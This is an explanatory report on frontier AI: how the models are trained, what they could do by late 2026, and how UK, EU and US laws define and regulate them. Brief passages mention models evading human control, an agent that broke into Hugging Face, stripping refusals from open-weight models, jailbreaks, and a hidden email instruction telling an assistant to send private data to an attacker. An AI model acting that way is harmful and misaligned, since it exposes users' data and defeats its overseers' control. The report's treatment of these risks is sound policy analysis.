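# Frontier AI: what the term covers, and why the same models are called immensely useful and potentially catastrophic

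## Foundation models, and what "frontier" adds

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, the kind that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The term entered policy in 2023, when researchers and governments began using it for models that might be powerful enough to endanger the public. Developers and governments say these models could greatly speed up science, medicine and software, but could also escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. Either claim is hard to judge without some idea of what these models are, how developers make them, and what the best of them could do by late 2026.

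Every frontier model is a foundation model. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced that term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it doesn't convey that such a model is unfinished and serves as a base for others to build on. They also meant "foundation" as a warning. Almost all the leading language systems of 2021 already derived from a few foundation models, so a defect in one of them would pass into everything built on it.

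Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a small set of them. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape into which a protein folds from its sequence of amino acids. It does this extremely well, but it can't summarise a contract. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, called AlphaFold, the Go-playing system AlphaGo and the image generator DALL·E 3 powerful, but set them aside because they are narrow.

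### How a developer makes one

A model of this kind is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the parameters, or weights) that turn an input into an output through repeated multiplication and addition. The numbers start out random. In pre-training, software feeds the network text from the web, books and computer code, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

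Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Bommasani and colleagues call this self-supervised learning. They stress that it removed the need for people to annotate examples by hand, the cost of which had limited how much earlier networks could learn.

This also explains most of the generality. The training text contains chemistry lectures, court judgments, Python programs and worked algebra, and no single method predicts all of it. Parameters that lower the error on algebra do something useful with algebra, and the same network also has to predict the court judgments. According to the UK government, a model that predicts the next word of code and mathematics very well is more likely to solve programming puzzles. Users of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters against its predecessor's 1.5 billion, found that they could set it a new task just by describing the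 task in words. Its developers had neither trained it for that nor expected it, according to Bommasani and colleagues. How much of this is reasoning and how much is memorised pattern was in dispute in 2023. Some evidence pointed to memorisation, since models did worse when somebody reworded a question so that it no longer resembled their training text.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on much smaller, curated sets of examples. Some sets teach it a specialism, and others bring its behaviour into line with what developers and users want, including which requests it should refuse. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction as much as pre-training.

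The next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, hardly featured in descriptions from 2023. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by testing whether code runs correctly or whether a number matches the known answer. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models now go through this stage, and that the gains were most striking where answers are easy to verify. Where answers are hard to verify, the method has little feedback to use. For example, it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was the right choice. Nearly every measurement from 2026 shows this unevenness between tasks.

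An agent is a model combined with a scaffold, a separate program that connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The scaffold prompts the model for a plan, carries out each step and feeds the result back to the model. This does not change the model's parameters. In 2023, the UK government noted that agents failed at most tasks and often got stuck in loops.

Training produces a file of parameters. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access, which lets them monitor requests, block some of them and withdraw the model. Others publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and fine-tune. The developer then has no practical way to recall the copies. Improving a model after pre-training takes little computing power, as does removing its refusals, so a wide range of people can do either with an open-weight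 model.

### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For an ordinary network a rule of thumb gives it closely enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly twice as many again, which makes four more. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

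6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) = 9.9 × 10²⁵, or about 10²⁶ operations.

A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second nonstop would need about 3,200 years for that. A hundred thousand such chips working together perfectly would need twelve days. The rule covers only pre-training. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models only the parameters used count.

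Developers were willing to pay for such runs because of scaling laws. By training many models of different sizes, researchers found that the error in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve as compute and data grow, so a developer can estimate a large model's error before training it. Each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar share of the error that can still be removed, so steady progress requires ever more spending. The laws predict only this error, and lowering it is not a goal in itself. Average scores over many practical tasks also rise fairly predictably, but particular skills do not arrive predictably, as a later section discusses.

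Compute is therefore a useful but rough indicator of ability, and it has become less reliable as algorithms have improved. According to UK government figures, the compute used in training grew by a factor of 55 million over the decade to 2023, while better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given result each year. Bengio and colleagues report that the advances of 2025 came largely without larger training runs.

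### What the models could do in late 2026

AI models have improved quickly at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of problems that take experts hours or days. The best models solved about 10% of them at the start of 2025 and about 25% by that October, according to Bengio and colleagues. In *AI #196*, a newsletter from November 2026, Zvi describes a rapid run of new proofs, with Google also taking part. He writes that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, though a newsletter is weak evidence for so large a claim. He adds that Anthropic has since cut the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

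For software and long tasks, the usual measure is the time horizon used by METR, a Berkeley organisation that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

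Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the series as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). From GPT-4 onwards, the figure doubled every four to five months on average.

The last figure is uncertain, with a METR confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there were too few failures to determine an upper limit. In May 2026 METR added a notice that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

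Equal multiples on this scale are not equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, so the early part of the curve probably overstates the models' progress, and the later part does so less.

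METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are those of someone new to the project. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's next round of tests, which had much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. When asked to design new evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this pattern from models trained on checkable answers.

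Developers' records of their own research show a similar unevenness. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents working alone inside the company succeed. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

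In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gets much lower figures from the same kind of data. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, agents manage real research tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than the horizons people extrapolate from benchmarks. Both readings can be right, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Part of Naam's gap also comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time a newcomer would take, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference still leaves a large gap of three or four times.

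METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published a report on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Human researchers remained in control of the work. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, so readers largely have to trust METR's attribution. Staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. The pace of progress only about doubled, which suggests that such self-reports are a poor guide to what the tools achieve overall.

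### Dual-use, from centrifuges to general models

Policymakers call a technology that can both help and harm "dual-use", a term older than AI. In export control, it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, agreed on a list of such goods. The list included a high-strength steel that can be used in the rotors of centrifuges, which enrich uranium for power stations and, with further enrichment, for bombs. Control by list works tolerably well here because the goods have specifications, so an official can check a shipment against the list.

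In the life sciences, the concern shifted from goods to knowledge. In 2004 a US National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out or published them, such as making a vaccine ineffective or making a pathogen spread more easily. A scientist preparing for a more contagious virus needs the same result as someone who wants to release one. Still, the worrying experiments were few enough to list, and they involved particular organisms in particular laboratories.

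A general model fits neither scheme well. Bengio and colleagues describe a biological worry that arises from the same abilities that help researchers design experiments and troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Similarly, the skill that finds a flaw in a program can be used to patch it or exploit it. There is no separate component to put on a list, and a developer who trained the ability away would also lose the useful work. A model can also be easier to copy, since an enrichment plant takes years to build and an open-weight model only has to be downloaded. In one respect, though, a model is easier to control. The seller of a centrifuge can't see how it is used after delivery, while a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can inspect each request and decline some.

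*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) excludes narrow systems from its definition of frontier AI, even dangerous ones. It gives the example of a drug-discovery system that researchers deliberately set to look for toxic molecules, which identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper argues that the harm from such systems is intended or at least foreseeable, and that rules aimed at the specific danger suit them better.

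"Frontier AI Regulation" gave "frontier" its policy meaning. The paper dealt with models whose dangers nobody can list in advance. It defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities, sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mass-producing tailored disinformation, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks and evading human control. Its contributors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

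Because that definition says "could", it includes models that have not been shown to have dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues said that the models in use in 2023 did not yet appear to have them. But nobody could predict which generation would, the existing models were already strong, and many of the proposed precautions have to start before anyone knows. They concluded that it would be prudent to assume that next-generation foundation models could be dangerous enough to qualify.

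That is a rule for handling models whose dangers are not yet known, not a finding about any model. Read literally, it covers every new generation of models, even if the last one proved harmless. They accepted that the scope would need refining as evidence came in, and that their wording was too imprecise for a regulation. As a first way to identify the models, they suggested the amount of training compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins.

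## How frontier AI is defined, and which models each definition covers

More than three years after that proposal, governments, companies and researchers still use several definitions. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, finds no agreed definition and distinguishes those based on relative capability, on danger and on training compute. US lawmakers have added tests based on the developer's size. The choice matters because a developer has no obligations under a law whose definition excludes its model.

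Four models show how much the definitions differ. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. It uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute in California, reads and writes only DNA sequences. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

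None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026. There are no public compute estimates for the closed models of 2026, and Ravindran and colleagues note that developers mostly don't disclose even the parameter counts. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the developer's word about whether a new closed model exceeds a legal threshold.

### The best models of the day

The UK government wrote the most widely copied definition for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It covered highly capable general-purpose models that can do many different tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which uses nearly the same words but adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The declaration could therefore include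 a system like Evo 2, which the UK's discussion paper would have excluded. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit in Seoul. Their definition covers "models or systems", so it includes agents as well as the models themselves.

GPT-4 was the standard when the UK government wrote that definition. By late 2026 newer models were far more capable, so it no longer qualifies. Grok 4 no longer qualifies either. But both models are as capable as they ever were, and any harm a person could do with GPT-4 in 2023 is still possible with an equally capable model.

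Fixing "today's" at November 2023 avoids this, but then every model that matches GPT-4 counts as frontier AI forever, including, before long, models that run on a laptop. The Seoul wording drops "today's", which suggests that the standard moves.

There is a reasonable case for excluding older models. Two years of public use reveal a lot about a model, and the least is known about the newest ones. Anderljung and colleagues also expected models to leave the category as society's defences improved and the risks became better understood. Under a relative definition, however, a model leaves as soon as enough better ones exist, whether or not defences have improved or its risks are better understood.

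Taken literally, the UK's phrase "match or exceed" is also strict, because it covers only the best model and its equals. Models' abilities are so uneven that the best at mathematics may not be the best at writing software. Anderljung and colleagues quote a looser definition from another 2023 paper. It covers models "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models", provided they also differ from existing ones in scale, design or mix of abilities. Kimi K2.5 might meet that definition but is unlikely to meet the UK's.

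The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) gives a much broader capability-based definition. It covers models "at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialized domains", along with the agents, groups of agents and robots built on them, and sets no threshold for parameters or compute. Evo 2 probably qualifies because it is a leading model in genetics.

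The AI committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, issued the report. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it. The writing group came from both of Zeng's institutions, as well as the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference's staff. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and a UNESCO regional office. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the position of any institution or country, so it is not a statement of Chinese government policy.

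In that report, whether a system counts as frontier AI also depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings. The same model could count as frontier AI when it controls laboratory equipment but not when it only answers questions. That is sensible in a survey of risks, since the danger depends on what a model is connected to. The definition would be hard to use in a law, because a developer couldn't tell before training whether the law would apply.

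### Models that could be dangerous

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI by the harm a model might do to people, regardless of how it ranks against other models. Their definition refers to models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The word "could" allows precautions to start before there is a finished model to examine.

Anderljung and colleagues left out narrow models partly because someone who deliberately builds a dangerous one is easier to hold liable, and they thought existing law should cover such cases. But their definition does include a foundation model that someone could fine-tune to be severely dangerous in one narrow field. Evo 2's makers call it a foundation model, and others can adapt it to many tasks in biology. However, its training data is all genetic, and Anderljung and colleagues say that a dataset confined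 to one subject, such as the weather, is not broad, so Evo 2 falls outside their definition.

The main difficulty is that somebody has to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this, and some of them therefore preferred a definition that does not require assessing the danger first. It defines frontier development as work that aims at new and broad AI capabilities, for example training a model with more compute than any system already in use.

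A rule that covers only record-breaking training runs also has a gap, because progress doesn't always come from larger runs. Epoch concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. The rule would therefore have missed GPT-5. It would also miss a company that was catching up, even if the company had never handled such a strong model before.

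In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues looked for a definition that a regulator could apply. One option was for an expert body to keep and revise a list of dangerous capabilities, but they worried that the list would grow until it overburdened developers. Another option was to start from the most capable models that testing had shown to be safe, and regulate only models expected to exceed them. The regulated group would then shrink as evidence of safety accumulated. However, a new model can be riskier than a safe one without being larger, because of better data or a new algorithm. They made no firm recommendation, and expected any workable definition to cover some harmless models.

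They would accept that drawback in order to act in time, and it affects three of the example models differently. GPT-4 falls outside the definition because they judged that the models of 2023 did not yet appear dangerous enough. Grok 4 is presumed to fall inside, as a state-of-the-art model of a later generation. Kimi K2.5 is stronger than GPT-4 but was not the best model when it came out, so whether the definition covers it is unknown until someone tests it.

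### Training compute thresholds

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used both danger and compute as criteria. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Models with safeguards still met the definition, since users might get around them.

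Nobody could apply those words without testing a model, so the order also set provisional thresholds for reporting to the government: 10²⁶ operations for models in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. GPT-4 was at a fifth of the general threshold. Evo 2 exceeds the biological threshold about twentyfold, but it came out a month after President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. None of the other compute rules described here has a separate threshold for biology.

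The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold, but only as a presumption. It puts extra duties on a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which is mainly one with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these relative to other models, again, as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have them, though its developer can argue that it is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results or the number of business users.

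GPT-4 is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU, although it no longer meets the UK's moving standard. By June 2025, Epoch had counted more than thirty models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold, so it is covered only if the Commission designates it. Evo 2 does not count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which use the ability to generate language, images or video as a criterion.

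California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. Of the four example models, only Grok 4 exceeds the threshold.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave 10²⁶ operations as an example threshold and estimated that this much compute would cost around $100 million or more. They liked the method because it is simple and because a developer that can afford such a run can also afford to comply with the rules. University groups and small firms can be sure they are exempt.

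The weakness they pointed out is that a fixed threshold ages. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, close to Epoch's estimate for language models. After three years, matching a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would require only:

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ = 10²⁶ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Kimi K2.5 used more than that. On this assumption, its training was equivalent to more than a 10²⁶ run with the methods of early 2023, even though the compute it used is far below the threshold. If the requirement only halves each year, as UK government figures suggest, the equivalent after three years is 1.25 × 10²⁵, and Kimi K2.5 falls short of it. The size of the gap depends heavily on a rate that nobody knows precisely. Both rates also describe progress in pre-training and leave out most of what reinforcement learning has added since.

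Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is a second gap in definitions based on training compute. Ravindran and colleagues describe it as a way to move reasoning ability from frontier models into cheap ones. Training the small model can take very little compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

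The law doesn't count the compute a developer uses to run a model, even if that compute runs a powerful group of agents. For example, Ravindran and colleagues report that OpenAI's claimed solution of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, took around 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. None of the compute used to run those agents would count.

Open-weight models raise another problem, because someone could download a model just below the threshold and train it further until its total training compute was above it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested light requirements for releasing models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁶, the two-order range would extend down to 10²⁴ and include Kimi K2.5.

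California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the broader objection in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The new law, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, includes a version of his concern. In it, the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

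Researchers disagree about how much this damages the method. Sara Hooker, who had contributed to the 2023 paper, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of objection the same year, arguing that compute should serve only as a first filter to select models for a closer look. Tests of those models should then decide which duties apply. This defence fits the EU's presumption well, but it is weaker for the state laws, under which a model below the threshold gets no closer look, however capable it is.

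Lawmakers can also update the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower it as algorithms improved, much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, would let an official raise its threshold, also 10²⁶, but not lower it. The official would have to take account of better algorithms, although these are a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because small firms will eventually be able to afford a run of 10²⁶. The threshold has to rise if the aim is to cover only the handful of leading developers, but fall if the aim is to cover every model with some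 dangerous ability.

### What counts as a catastrophe in law

These state laws use compute to determine which models are covered, and they require the developers of those models to look for "catastrophic risk." Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives SB 53's definition of the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier draft set the threshold for human harm at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

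The incident must also involve a model that helped someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The law excludes risks from publicly accessible information, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It also doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage.

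These conditions exclude a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, since no single incident reaches $1 billion. They also exclude a devastating cyberattack in which a human hacker gave the orders and the model only helped, because the cyberattack clause covers only attacks with no human meaningfully in charge.

The FRONTIER Act would close that last gap. It keeps the figures of 50 people and $1 billion but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list. It also requires that the help not be publicly available, and anything that comes from another foundation model doesn't count as public. So a developer couldn't defend its model by pointing out that an open-weight model gives the same instructions.

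### Tests of the developer

SB 53 applies its main duties only to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Frontier developers below that figure publish a less demanding transparency report, according to the California State Assembly, but they too must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, agreed a similar $500 million test with the legislature when she signed the RAISE Act. Counting affiliates matters for xAI, the developer of Grok 4, because it bought the social network X in 2025, and X's revenue alone is well above $500 million.

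In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a test that would also cover companies that spend heavily but have little revenue. A developer would be covered if it had either around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

Under the FRONTIER Act a developer would have to meet both kinds of condition, measured over the previous three years. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), published by one of the bill's sponsors, sets out three levels:

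| Level | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

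At every level, the developer must have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The federal and California tests can classify the same company differently. A company with $100 million in revenue over three years and $2 billion in spending would count as large only under the federal bill, while one with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI would count as large only in California.

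Jay Obernolte, the bill's other lead sponsor, argues in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that oversight should focus on the largest developers and the most advanced models so that it does not hold back American innovation. The legal scholars Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan gave a different reason for such tests in 2025, arguing that much of the risk lies in how a company works, including how it secures its models and uses them internally. A rule aimed at the company also avoids the need to redefine a model each time training methods change.

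The obvious gap in these definitions is a small firm with a strong model. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion by 2025 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. A company with no sales can't be "large" under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, whatever it spends. It would still owe a transparency report if it deployed a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's either-or test would cover it once its spending was high enough. Even that test would miss a small firm that built a strong model while spending little, and it would also miss a university.

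The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers a system whose training would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, if the operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this would leave out a new model for much of its first year on sale. It would also leave out models a company uses only internally. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would not have covered the model the agent was using, because OpenAI had not released it. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act can cover a model before anyone outside the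 company has access to it.

The table applies the main definitions to the four models as of December 2026.

| Definition | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 2023 and Seoul 2024, as a moving standard | No longer | No longer | No | No |
| World Internet Conference | No longer | No longer | Doubtful | Probably |
| Anderljung and colleagues | No | Presumed | Needs testing | No |
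| US order of 2023, reporting thresholds (rescinded) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ | Presumed | Presumed | Only if designated | No |
| SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 and FRONTIER Act, 10²⁶ | No | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53's $500 million test as well | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the four models meets every definition. Grok 4 comes closest, although it is no longer among the best. Kimi K2.5, the newest and the only general-purpose one that anyone can download, does not clearly meet any of them.

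### Which definitions are in force

The UK, Bletchley and Seoul definitions never had legal force. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which Trahan's office lists with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes.

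*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. The accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but the order can't repeal those laws by itself.

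The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has been before House committees since 23 July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

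On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act was also still in committee in late November. Both bills lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues say it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

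## The governments' case

Governments mostly agree that frontier AI could bring large benefits and that some of its risks are severe, but they disagree about how to secure the benefits. The UK government in 2023, and later California, held that a country has to manage the severe risks or it may lose the benefits too. The Trump administration holds that leading the world in AI is the best security, so slowing down is the greater danger. Yet in June 2026 it issued an order that took two leading American models offline for almost three weeks.

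### Safety as a condition of the benefits

In its discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, the UK government called loss of trust the overarching risk. If AI stopped being trustworthy, or people stopped trusting it, the public might permanently lose its potential benefits to medicine, transport and public services. Nuclear power is a precedent. In 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and by 1990 Italy had closed all its reactors, even though the Chernobyl reactor was in another country and of a different type.

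The paper also explained why companies might not prevent such an accident by themselves. A developer that releases a dangerous model suffers only part of the harm, much as a factory does with its carbon emissions. Developers also compete, so one may fall behind if it alone spends heavily on safety.

The UK government openly acknowledged that experts disagreed. Many thought loss of control very unlikely, and some said that worrying about it distracted from present harms. Others thought that losing control could be permanent and catastrophic. The paper concentrated on evidence for the risks and carried a note that it was not government policy. It concluded only that the risks needed more research, however likely they were, which is hard to dispute. Its claim that the benefits "can only be realised if the risks are mitigated" is too strong, because people were already getting useful work out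 of models whose safeguards were easy to bypass. A weaker claim is enough to support the argument, namely that one bad enough accident could prevent much of the later benefit.

The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They said that nobody fully understands the models' capabilities, which makes the risks hard to predict. But they called for proportionate, pro-innovation regulation and took on no binding duties.

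### Three problems for ordinary regulation

Most AI rules apply to particular uses, such as policing or running a power grid. Anderljung and colleagues argued that such rules would miss some of the worst risks of frontier models, and gave three reasons.

They called the first the unexpected capabilities problem. Particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes appeared suddenly as developers added compute, though researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. A general model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all, and what it can do also changes after release. Users found that models solved problems better when asked to reason step by step, and customers can fine-tune a model or connect it to a search engine. Years after GPT-3 came out, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Tests before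 release therefore can't establish the limits of what a model will be able to do. Without knowing what a model can do, a regulator can't tell in advance which users to watch.

Developers can't reliably keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities, even the ones they know about. This is the deployment safety problem. Users find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that the model reads. For example, an email that looks harmless might tell the recipient's AI assistant to send private data to the attacker.

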